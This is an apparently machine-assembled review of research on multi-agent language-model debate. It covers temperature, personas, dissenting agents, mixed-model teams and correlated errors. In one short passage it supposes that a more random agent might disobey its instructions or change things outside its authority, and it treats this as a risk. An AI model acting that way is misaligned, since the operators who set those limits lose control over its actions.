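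Debate scored higher than self-correction on MMLU-Hard at 0.7, but the difference was not significant, and it arose mostly because self-correction got worse.

The conformity figures may overstate how often agents drop their own reasoning and adopt the most common answer among their peers, which is what they are meant to measure. In its experiments with mixed teams and with the reasoning model, the paper counts every agent that holds the most common answer, including agents that held it from the start. If the main figures use the same count, much of the 85.5% on MMLU-Hard is agreement that existed before the agents read each other's answers. The paper's conclusion that a higher temperature amplifies conformity also rests on GSM-Hard alone, because on MMLU-Hard the figure fell as the temperature rose.

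*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) better separates conformity from agents changing their answers on their own. On science questions from GPQA-Diamond, raising the temperature increased the share of answers that agents changed when reconsidering by themselves, from 39% to 47%. Changes the study attributes strictly to conformity stayed between 26% and 29%. A higher temperature thus made the agents' answers less stable without making the agents noticeably more independent of one another.

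### More words but not more ideas

Open-ended conversations allow a wider range of temperatures, because no answer has to be correct. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents talk for 200 rounds without a topic, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different words about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini.

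However, the range of meaning shrank. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved from its opening, using the cosine distance between embeddings, which fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. This is probably because text at temperature 2 is close to gibberish from the first round, and passages of gibberish resemble each other. Intermediate temperatures brought no reliable gain either, although with only three runs per condition the study could have missed a small one.

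In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three agents proposed ideas either as equals or under a leader who set the direction. The equals produced more varied ideas at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, so raising the temperature did not remove the difference. A leader may therefore get a hesitant team to act but also narrow the ideas it considers.

### Raising the temperature only after a stall

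In all of these group experiments, the researchers set the temperature before the agents began. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have raised the temperature of a group of communicating agents after it stalled and compared it with a stalled group left alone. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* proposes raising the temperature when a group stalls, but does not measure whether the group then recovers.

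*PINNForge* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system, which searches for good designs of neural networks that solve physics equations. One language model proposes new designs using five strategies, ranging from cautious refinement to deliberate novelty, and a program trains and scores each design. When the scores stop improving, the program can run an "escape generation", which raises the temperature of every strategy by 0.15.

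Adding 0.15 to the temperature affects the cautious strategy more than the novelty strategy, because the effect depends on the ratio of the new temperature to the old one. The cautious strategy goes from 0.20 to 0.35, which would reduce a 95% preference to about 84%. The novelty strategy goes from 0.58 to 0.73, which would reduce the same preference to about 91%.

PINNForge had the lowest average error on 24 of 25 equations, but this is little evidence of whether the escape step helped. Yu and colleagues removed the background knowledge, the feedback and the reuse of earlier designs one at a time, but they never removed only the temperature increase. The five strategies are also separate prompts to one model, not agents in conversation.

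### Which stalls randomness can reach

The theoretical case for randomness is strongest when identical agents are deadlocked, because randomness can make them choose differently. If five dining philosophers choose independently and all reach the same way 90% of the time, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would cut that to about 70%. An ordering rule is still a more reliable fix. *DPBench* found fewer deadlocks under random play, but it didn't vary the models' temperature.

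Raising the temperature is less suitable for the billing team's reviewer and tester, whose instructions make them wait for each other. It could free them only by making one of them disobey. The same applies to the invoice date, which every agent treats as outside its authority to correct. An agent random enough to correct it anyway may also change things it should leave alone.

There is some evidence from groups on loops and coordination, but all of it concerns preventing failure rather than recovering from it. *GPTNT* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game. In preliminary runs, models repeated unproductive thoughts and actions at temperatures of 0.3 or below, so the researchers chose 0.6. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports 7,150 trials in which groups of 3 to 15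 GPT-4.1 agents had to coordinate. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 60%. Each extra agent lowered the odds by about 8%, so this increase in temperature offset the effect of adding roughly five agents.

When a group has stagnated on a wrong idea, randomness helps only if there is a way to recognise a better one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a model solved different hard problems at different temperatures, including some it did not solve with more samples at one temperature. The model made each attempt independently, without any group discussion. The billing team could likewise generate several repairs at different temperatures, leaving the debate about time zones out of the prompts, and keep the repair that passes the most tests.

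## Giving agents different prompts, personas and roles

Giving agents different prompts lets the designer choose how they differ, instead of relying on the random variation that a higher temperature produces. In a survey of 151 debate designs, Motger and colleagues found that 54% give at least two agents distinct personas, while only 28% mix models. Designers usually assign the personas by hand. They seldom test diversity as a separate variable, so the survey could not establish which kinds of diversity improve a debate. Its searches ended in July 2025, and some later experiments isolate the effect of diversity better.

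### Four changes that share a name

"Prompt diversity" can mean giving agents different identities, different methods, a duty to object, or different information or authority. Suppose the billing team has decided that time zones are causing its nine failing tests and has stopped making progress.

The orchestrator could give the reviewer a new persona, such as a cautious accountant. The reviewer might then focus on different details, but it would still read the same record and have the same powers.

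A new method could produce new evidence. If the tester has to write a small program that reproduces the failure, it may find that the test still fails when the clock is fixed.

Requiring an agent to object could stop the team from accepting time zones as the cause too easily, but the requirement won't necessarily help the agent find the real cause.

New information, such as customer records given only to the reviewer, could supply the missing clue. An agent given new authority could correct the impossible invoice date, which each agent leaves to another. The odd/even rule in the dining philosophers problem and the use of team leads in the budget task also changed what agents should do, rather than their personas.

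### Fifty extreme personas

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested identities on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. The models answered 100 questions in each of four areas: arithmetic, school maths (GSM8K), academic subjects (MMLU) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). They also wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists.

The researchers wrote 100 personas, 50 with moderate professional styles and 50 extreme. They used the moderate ones only for early calibration, so every team in the results was built from extreme personas. These include a systems engineer who looks for error states, but also a pirate captain, an infant who can't yet speak and a Zen master who communicates in riddles. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary professional personas.

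To find the most diverse team for each model, the researchers had the model turn each persona's description into an embedding. They then scored each team by the determinant of its table of cosine similarities. For three personas that all have similarity *s* to one another, this is

*D* = (1 − *s*)²(1 + 2*s*)

The score is 1 if the personas are unrelated, 0.5 if *s* is 0.5, and 0.028 if *s* is 0.9. The researchers calculated it for all 19,600 possible trios.

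Each debate had three agents, who gave three rounds of answers and then voted. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. This matches the number of answers but not the total tokens. Debate used 3.4 times as many, because the agents had to reread the discussion. These are the average scores:

| Task | One agent | Vote of nine | Debate | Debate with the most diverse personas |
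|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Biographies, correct claims | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

Debate beat a single agent on the three tasks with clear room for improvement but never clearly beat the vote, so its advantage seems to come from producing more answers. Personas removed part of that advantage, with significant losses on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The small loss on arithmetic came almost entirely from one model, Ministral, which fell from 96% to 54%.

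The biography scores are less reliable. The score for voting combines claims from nine biographies per person, compared with three for debate. Personas made the scores much lower when the judge was a Google model, but not when it was either of the two OpenAI models.

### A cost of personas or a cost of diversity

Diverse personas might do harm because of their diversity or because assigning any personas does harm. To separate these explanations, Ferreira and colleagues tested eleven trios of personas per model, ranging from the most similar to the most different. The most similar trio scored below ordinary debate by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. As the personas became more different, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, with a gain of 2.9 points on MMLU.

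The researchers call this loss a "persona tax" and suggest that playing a character uses up capacity that a small model needs for the task. The experiment gives better evidence that personas lower accuracy than it does for this explanation. Some personas lowered accuracy by as much as 21 points more than others, so the most similar trios may have done badly because of the particular instructions in their personas. The agents with personas also ran at a temperature of 1, while those in ordinary debate used a range from 0.5 to just under 1.

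More diverse personas did not make the agents disagree more in their first answers, so the experiment does not rule out that varied answers would help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes a more direct approach: generate extra candidate answers and start the debate with a varied subset. A fair test of this approach would have to count the compute used to generate the extra answers.

Stronger models generally lost less accuracy. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model, the most diverse persona team beat the vote of nine by 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. With 100 questions per task, those gaps are only four questions on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA.

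### Temperature and mixed models in the same study

Ferreira and colleagues tested the effect of varying temperature when answers were generated independently, without discussion. They compared votes in which every answer used a temperature of 1 with votes in which the temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.41 points, which chance could easily explain. This doesn't rule out a benefit for agents that talk to one another.

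To test model diversity, the researchers formed 80 teams, each with three different models. Debate scored 88.4%, while a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models scored 89.4%. The difference was small but statistically significant, and a second set of problems gave nearly the same result. Three-agent teams built from two models scored 1.6 to 2.7 points lower with debate, although only the larger loss was significant. Five-agent teams built from four models did about equally well with debate or voting. Debate did significantly better in only a few subgroups, such as trios of strong models, where it led by 0.4 points.

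Because both sides used the same models, these comparisons measure the effect of discussion, not of mixing models. The paper's conclusion that diversity fails on every axis is therefore too broad. In 19 combinations of team and task, groups of weak or middling models beat their best member by at least 10 points after debating. Their average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with the vote. But the best member worked alone, so some of the gain probably came from the group giving more answers. Comparing the vote with nine answers from the best member would show how much mixing contributed.

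Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. This result is more relevant to groups that agree too early. The mixed teams may have a real advantage, or their wrong majorities may more often have been two against one, and so easier to overturn. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed at about that level through the fifth round.

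Some of the apparent stagnation was a software problem. Long discussions exceeded the context limits set for five models, whose agents then returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Fixing this cut debate's average disadvantage against the vote from 1.84 points to 0.06. If agents return empty answers late in a debate, operators should check the context limit before changing the agents' personas.

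### Why five professions converge

Giving agents different professions can make their creative work more varied at first, but the variety may not last. Nguyen and colleagues assigned five agents the roles of economist, psychologist, lawyer, doctor and historian. Their first drafts varied more than those of identical agents, but over two rounds of debate both groups lost variety at about the same rate.

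The debate procedure probably explains much of this, because every agent read all the other agents' drafts and was told to combine the best parts. A profession defines what an agent knows, but it gives a historian little reason to reject a good plot idea that the economist has just adopted.

Nguyen and colleagues measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many effectively different texts a set contains. A program first calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of texts. It then divides the resulting table by the number of texts and finds the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which show how the variety is spread across independent directions. The score is

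*V* = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Five identical texts score 1 and five unrelated texts score 5. If three texts are copies of one story and the other two are copies of an unrelated story, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a score of 1.96.

The researchers applied the score both to the drafts within a debate and to the final texts from five separate debates. In their experiments, ordinary debate reduced variety both within and between debates. They argue that variety within each debate is necessary for variety between debates, but that isn't true in general, since a group could agree completely on a ghost story in one run and on a robbery in the next.

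Their alternative, Creative-MAD, adds two mechanisms. Each agent gets a "cognitive lens", which is an instruction to approach the task analytically, emotionally, critically, by analogy or practically. Each agent also reads only the two drafts that differ most in meaning from its own. These are average results over four creative tasks, with variety measured between the final texts of separate runs:

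| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma-3-12B | Variety, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 69.8 | 1.96 | 78.1 | 2.18 |
| Best of five, no discussion | 71.2 | 1.96 | 79.3 | 2.16 |
| Ordinary debate | 77.8 | 1.91 | 83.2 | 2.08 |
| Debate with five professions | 78.1 | 2.01 | 83.0 | 2.20 |
| Creative-MAD | 77.8 | 2.41 | 82.9 | 2.56 |

Creative-MAD produced more varied work than ordinary debate, but not better work on average. Qwen's scientific ideas scored 2.5 points lower on quality with Creative-MAD than with ordinary debate. The improvement over a single agent therefore came from discussion, and the added diversity mostly preserved alternatives.

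### What the lenses and the reading rule each add

Agents given only the lenses began about as varied as the five professions but converged more slowly. Agents given only the reading rule began less varied but converged the slowest. Each mechanism increased variety between runs without much effect on quality, and using both increased it most.

To test the reading rule, Nguyen and colleagues kept the lenses and changed which two drafts each agent read. On scientific ideas, variety was 2.75 when agents read the most similar drafts, 2.88 when they read random ones and 3.04 when they read the most different. Quality scores stayed within a point of each other. Variety followed the same order on problems to be solved with household objects.

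Extra computation can't explain these gains, because Creative-MAD made as many model calls as ordinary debate and read about 30% fewer tokens. Better instructions might explain part of the lenses' advantage over professions, since each lens lists questions for the agent to ask and the program repeats the lens in every round. Repeating the professions as forcefully might also have slowed the agents' convergence.

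Some of the variety came from failing to do the task. One run, asked how to carry an antique lamp with a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, produced a reflection on the lamp's value and never explained how to carry it. Another, asked for a haiku, produced an essay about haiku. But such failures weren't typical. Human judges found Creative-MAD's texts more varied than those from ordinary debate in 35 of 40 comparisons. They preferred Creative-MAD on quality 9 times and ordinary debate 10 times, with 21 ties.

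Nguyen and colleagues also tried teams of five different models:

| Method | Quality, scientific ideas | Variety, scientific ideas | Quality, household problems | Variety, household problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five, no discussion | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Ordinary debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |
| Creative-MAD | 84.3 | 3.91 | 84.2 | 3.08 |

Ordinary discussion made the work more alike even in these mixed teams, so using different models did not remove the pressure to converge. The lenses and the reading rule more than made up for the lost variety.

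### Different ways of solving a problem

Psychologists use the term *mental set* for the habit of sticking with a familiar approach to problems even when it doesn't work. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, observed something similar in language models. A debate in which every agent used the same method could keep failing on a problem that another method solved.

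They therefore gave three copies of a model different methods. One reasoned step by step, another began with the general principle, and the third wrote a Python program. The agents gave two rounds of answers and then voted. The tests were 700 competition maths problems from the MATH benchmark and the science questions of GPQA:

| Method | MATH, GPT-4o-mini | MATH, Llama-3-70B | GPQA, GPT-4o-mini | GPQA, Llama-3-70B |
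|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, step by step | 67.3% | 41.4% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Vote of three, step by step | 68.6% | 43.9% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Best debate with one shared method | 70.6% | 46.4% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| Debate with different methods | 71.1% | 45.7% | 41.9% | 41.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because those debates had the same number of agents and rounds. On MATH, agents using different methods solved four more problems with GPT-4o-mini and five fewer with Llama. On GPQA, they scored about 1.5 points higher with each model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The vote is a weaker control because it used three answers and the debates used six.

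The choice of method may matter more than variety. Llama did best on MATH when all three agents wrote programs, probably because a program can do calculations that the model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues also report that two rounds of debate with different methods did better than five rounds with a shared method, and that ordinary debate was levelling off by the fifth round. This suggests that using different methods helps more than adding rounds, but the agents had different methods from the start, so the test doesn't show whether switching methods would restart a stalled debate.

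A debate with one agent arguing for an answer, another arguing against it and a moderator scored 62.4% on MATH with GPT-4o-mini, lower than a single agent. The two setups differed in their whole procedure, so the personas may not be the only cause of the lower score. *When Debate Fails* (Oh et al., 2025) reports that varying the prompts given to one model led to better decisions in strategic tasks. But the method also improves the strategic knowledge the model works from, so the gain could come from better instructions.

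### An agent that has to object

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) added a dissenting agent to groups that answer medical questions. They call it a catfish agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving.

A moderator first sorts each question by difficulty. For questions of medium difficulty, specialist agents give separate diagnoses and then discuss them, while the catfish agent watches for agreement reached without proper scrutiny. If it finds any, it objects, more strongly if the others agreed quickly and uncritically. The discussion ends if the agents agree and two objections in a row fail to produce real disagreement. This is close to injected diversity, because the dissent responds to signs of premature consensus.

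The researchers tested parts of the design on hard questions from MedQA, with GPT-4o behind every agent. An answer counted as silent if no agent responded in the discussion:

| Condition | Accuracy, all questions | Silent, questions of medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No catfish agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Beside the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| In both places, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
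| In both places, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The full design was 14 points more accurate than the version without dissent, a large gain. But the scores are whole numbers, so the test probably had only about 100 questions, and the five points credited to the adjusted tone could easily be due to chance.

A group will naturally be less silent if one member has to speak, so less silence doesn't explain much by itself. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant association between silence and wrong diagnoses in two earlier medical systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, but this doesn't show that silence caused the mistakes. On MedQA, silent answers made up 61% of all MDAgents' answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For MedAgents the figures were 64% and 62%, so its silent answers on that benchmark were not wrong more often than the rest.

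The extra agent and extra turns could also have helped. The study has no control in which a neutral agent uses the same number of tokens to ask the group to check its answer. On the same questions, GPT-4o scored 37% with an ordinary vote, 45% with a multi-persona method and 48% with an automatically designed workflow. The catfish system scored only two points higher than the best of these.

Wang and colleagues also report an average gain of 12.7 points across nine medical benchmarks, comparing a catfish team running on OpenAI's o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 working alone. Because the comparison changes the model and adds both a team and assigned dissent, we can't tell how much the dissent contributed.

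An objection may help mainly by raising something the group has overlooked. In one case, a team was considering new drugs for a patient with diabetes and kidney disease. The catfish agent, acting as a kidney specialist, pointed out that the drugs didn't directly address the patient's high blood pressure, and the team changed its recommendation. Qian describes a similar change in a debate about survey questions, where an agent switched its answer after another agent explained how people ordinarily read the question. Such switches occurred in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns.

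### When a role changes more than style

The evidence that prompts mainly change style is strongest for prompts that assign an identity. Ferreira and colleagues' personas didn't increase disagreement, and the five professions didn't keep agents from converging. Qian's friendly and hostile instructions changed how much agreement agents expressed but rarely changed their answers. A high Vendi score may also partly reflect style, because embeddings can capture tone as well as ideas. But when Nguyen and colleagues asked human judges about different approaches to the task, the judges found more of them, so style probably doesn't explain all of the added variety.

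The case for roles is stronger when they give an agent a duty or power that another agent lacks. On the teams that built the sepsis program, putting one coder in charge of the whole system helped, while telling every coder that it was responsible for the whole system did not reliably help. The useful difference was in authority and responsibility, which an orchestrator could assign to one of several identical agents.

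Different information may help for a similar reason. Qian recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences in behaviour, but does not test this. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found the clearest benefits of debate when participants had unequal information. On this reasoning, the billing team would gain more from letting the tester run the failing test with a fixed clock than from asking it to discuss time zones as a sceptical accountant. If the test still failed, the other agents would have a reason to abandon their theory, whatever persona the tester had.

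## Combining different models in one team

Agents that run on the same model share its knowledge gaps, even when their prompts differ. A team of different models might fill some of those gaps, because models trained on different data can fail on different problems. But to do better than its best member, the team needs similarly skilled models that make different errors, and a way to identify the right answer when they disagree.

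### A vote that loses to its best member

Suppose models A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. A is right 80% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right in these cases:

| Models that are right | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 28.8% |
| A and one of the others | 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 38.4% |
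| B and C, but not A | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 7.2% |
| Total | | 74.4% |

The vote is 7.7 percentage points more accurate than the average of the three models but 5.6 points less accurate than A alone. A study that used the average as its baseline would report a gain, even though replacing A with the team would produce more wrong answers. The fair baseline is therefore the best single model.

Giving A a heavier vote would not make the team better than A. A is right and both others are wrong on 12.8% of questions, while they are both right and A is wrong on only 7.2%, so the best rule is to follow A every time. A simple majority vote would beat A only if B and C were each right more than two thirds of the time. Shared errors would lower the team's accuracy further. If B and C always gave the same answer, they would win every vote, and the team would be right only 60% of the time.

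On 96.8% of the questions, at least one of the three independent models is right, so the team becomes much more useful if there is a way to identify a right answer, such as the tests for the billing program.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs of models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

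Choosing models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same company made the same mistakes about 2 points more often than other pairs. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher matched its partners' mistakes about 5.5 points more often. The strongest models, which a team would most want to combine, therefore tended to make the most similar mistakes.

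Some of this similarity may come from errors in the official answers to MMLU questions, which both leaderboards use. When the official answer is wrong, two models that agree on the right answer count as sharing a mistake. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which matters just as much for a vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

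*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. For the nine models in the study, which served as judges, *r* was 0.391. Five such judges are worth about 2 votes, nine are worth 2.2, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than 2.6. On all three datasets, the best judge alone did at least as well as the whole panel.

A panel of fifteen models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also scored lower than its best member, 84.3% against 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as a sign that the group collectively knew the answers. This is weak evidence, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

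Correlated errors also weaken stopping rules, such as HCP-MAD's, that end a debate when two different models agree.

### Mixed debates against uniform ones

*M3MAD-Bench* compares mixed teams with the best uniform team, in which every agent runs on the same model. The mixed teams had three agents drawn from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies on three text datasets and three datasets with images:

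| Questions | Debate method | Worst uniform team | Mixed team | Best uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Text | One agent must oppose | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text | Different ways of reasoning | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Images | Ordinary | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Images | One agent must oppose | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Images | Different ways of reasoning | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

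The mixed teams beat the best uniform team once, and that win is doubtful because a uniform team of Qwen2.5-VL-7B agents averages 49.5% in the benchmark's main results, almost level with the mixed team, with the same method on the same datasets. The main results also differ by up to 3.6 points from the other figures for the best uniform teams, and using them would put the mixed teams slightly ahead in ordinary debate. Mixing clearly protected against choosing a bad model, which is useful to an operator who can't test the models first.

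A mixed team can also do worse than a uniform team of either of its models. When Bertalanič and Fortuna ran their GSM-Hard debates with a mixed team of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 33.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the uniform Qwen teams and 39.3% for the uniform Llama teams. Accuracy showed a similar drop when the agents corrected themselves separately, so discussion wasn't the only cause. The mixed result comes from a single run on 100 problems, far fewer than the Qwen teams answered, so the true gap could be quite different. In eight comparisons covering this team and a team of Llama and Ministral, the mixed team did worse than the best uniform team six times.

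More encouraging results come from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, a paper later renamed *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They took four existing debate methods and changed only the model behind each reply, picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random every time. An agent could therefore start a debate on one model and continue on the other. These are the averages over nine benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming:

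| Debate method | All GPT-4o-mini | All Llama-3.1-70B | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

The paper reports relative gains of 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two uniform teams. Compared with the better uniform team, the mixed team scored 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points higher with three of the methods and 1.7 points lower with AgentVerse. The two larger gains are well beyond the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to questions that only one of the uniform teams had solved.

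Even so, the mixed debates did not beat GPT-4o-mini working alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of multi-agent systems and found that 53 of 123 apparent gains over a single answer disappeared when the baseline could sample several answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes that the mixed-model comparison lacks such a baseline.

Other results in the same paper allow a comparison between mixed debate and GPT-4o-mini alone. On the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, a vote among GPT-4o-mini's answers averages 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the best mixed debate. On all nine benchmarks, a single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0%, compared with 76.7% for that debate. However, the agents in the debate were not told to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved mixed debates, so they might come out ahead in a fairer test.

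### Asking the best model again

Models can also combine their work without debating. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a method in which several models answer separately and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers. The paper reports that using several different models consistently gave better results.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variety of models was responsible. It kept the aggregator but replaced the answers of six different models with six answers from the best one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4, the mixed version won 59.1% of comparisons and the resampled version won 65.7%. The best of the six models won 53.1% by itself and the weakest won 25.4%, so mixing lowered the average quality of the answers the aggregator read. The 2024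 paper had made a similar comparison and got a different result, which Li and colleagues suspect was because it used a weaker model.

They also combined three specialists, each the best model at general knowledge, code or maths. On every subject, six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried, but choosing that specialist requires knowing the subject in advance. When one team had to handle all three subjects, two of the mixtures averaged 59.9% and 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six answers from the best all-round model. A lead that small could easily come from picking the best of 13 mixtures after seeing the results.

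Across about 70 combinations of models and temperatures per subject, results improved with both the models' average accuracy and the variety of their answers, measured by the Vendi score. A one-standard-deviation increase in average accuracy was associated with 1.4 to 3.2 times as much improvement as a one-standard-deviation increase in variety.

### When agents exchange complete solutions

A mixed team may start with useful differences and then lose them through discussion. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested this on 11 optimisation tasks, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored solutions as the agents worked, and a second, often stricter program scored the final choice. Every run had the same limits, including 200,000 tokens and ten minutes, and most conditions had five runs per task.

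The mixed teams combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while each uniform team used one model. In both kinds of team, one debater had instructions to explore unusual strategies and ran at a temperature of 0.9, while the other had instructions to use established methods and ran at 0.5. The comparison therefore shows what different models add to agents that already differ in instructions and temperature.

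Ann and colleagues compared ten ways of working, four of them for a single agent. For the teams, they calculated how much the final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from what the same agents achieved separately:

| How the team worked | Uniform team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Critique loop: a solver, a reviewer and a refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
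| Debate: two agents exchange critiques, then another merges their work | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Plan: one agent divides the work among the others | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Mixture of agents: agents work separately, then another combines the results | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Compared with having the same models work separately, chains, critique loops and debates helped uniform teams but hurt mixed ones. Three different models working separately are hard to beat because a program can keep whichever solution scores best, and a mixed team loses some of that advantage when its models communicate. The losses for mixed teams therefore don't mean that mixed debates scored below uniform debates.

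The scores from each round of debate suggest when the loss occurs. Lower scores are better on both of these tasks:

| Task | Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases | Uniform | 436 | 132 | 66 |
| Difference bases | Mixed | 889 | 72 | 274 |
| Erdős overlap | Uniform | 4.61 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Erdős overlap | Mixed | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

By round 2, the agents had exchanged only critiques. In round 3 they read each other's complete solutions, and the mixed teams got worse while the uniform teams kept improving. The mixed teams still finished ahead on the Erdős task.

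Ann and colleagues' measurements only partly support their conclusion that complete solutions make agents converge. In mixed debates on difference bases, the distance between one round's solution and the next fell from 0.96 to 0.48, compared with 0.95 to 0.89 in uniform debates. This distance measures how much the solution changed between rounds, not how alike the agents had become. The average distance between solutions was 0.312 for debate, almost the same as the 0.315 for mixed agents that worked separately. It was lower, at 0.229, for the mixture of agents, the method the paper credits with avoiding the loss. The drop in round 3 could also come from the merging step, if that round includes it.

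An operator with a scoring program can avoid the damage from a bad round by keeping the best version from any round. The experiment also did this, so a bad third round should have wasted tokens without lowering the final score.

Mixing models in a debate had opposite effects on two tasks with strict rules. When agents had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, mixed debates produced a valid solution in ten of ten runs, compared with two of ten for uniform debates. When they had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced, mixed debates succeeded in none of ten runs, compared with six of ten for uniform debates.

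Ann and colleagues suggest that critique helps when a fault is easy to find and repair. An overweight selection can be fixed by swapping in a lighter item, while three evenly spaced numbers can be hard to spot among many combinations. This explanation is plausible, but there were only two tasks, and the added models may have been better at one and worse at the other.

The experiment also supports mixing in one respect, since different models led on different tasks. Claude was best at packing circles, GPT-4o at the Erdős task and Gemini at difference bases. When a program picked the best of three separate solutions, mixed teams averaged 0.349 over nine tasks, compared with 0.250 for three copies of Gemini and 0.215 for three of GPT-4o. The paper describes the mixed average as comparable to the best uniform team's, presumably three copies of Claude.

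In a further test, with ten runs per condition on three tasks, the estimated gain from model diversity was 0.188. Without the Erdős task, the gain was 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the Erdős task, the mixed teams averaged 0.50 to 0.57, while the uniform team they were compared with scored below 0.1. A team made up only of copies of GPT-4o would probably have beaten the mixed teams, because GPT-4o submitted the same constant function on every Erdős run and scored 0.710.

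### Why the studies disagree

Differences in skill explain many of the losses, but careful selection can produce a small gain instead. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) tests a method that picks three models from 11 open models of similar size, based on their accuracy and how much their errors and preferences differ. On seven benchmarks, these teams averaged 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for the three most accurate models and 71.9% for three random ones. The models didn't exchange messages, and a trained program combined their answers. The method gives its two measures of difference weights of only 0.13 and 0.05, compared with 1 for accuracy.

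A less accurate model can be the better addition to a team if it fails on different questions from the other members. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's errors as partly due to a common factor and partly its own. The larger the common part, the less another model's vote adds, however accurate that model is.

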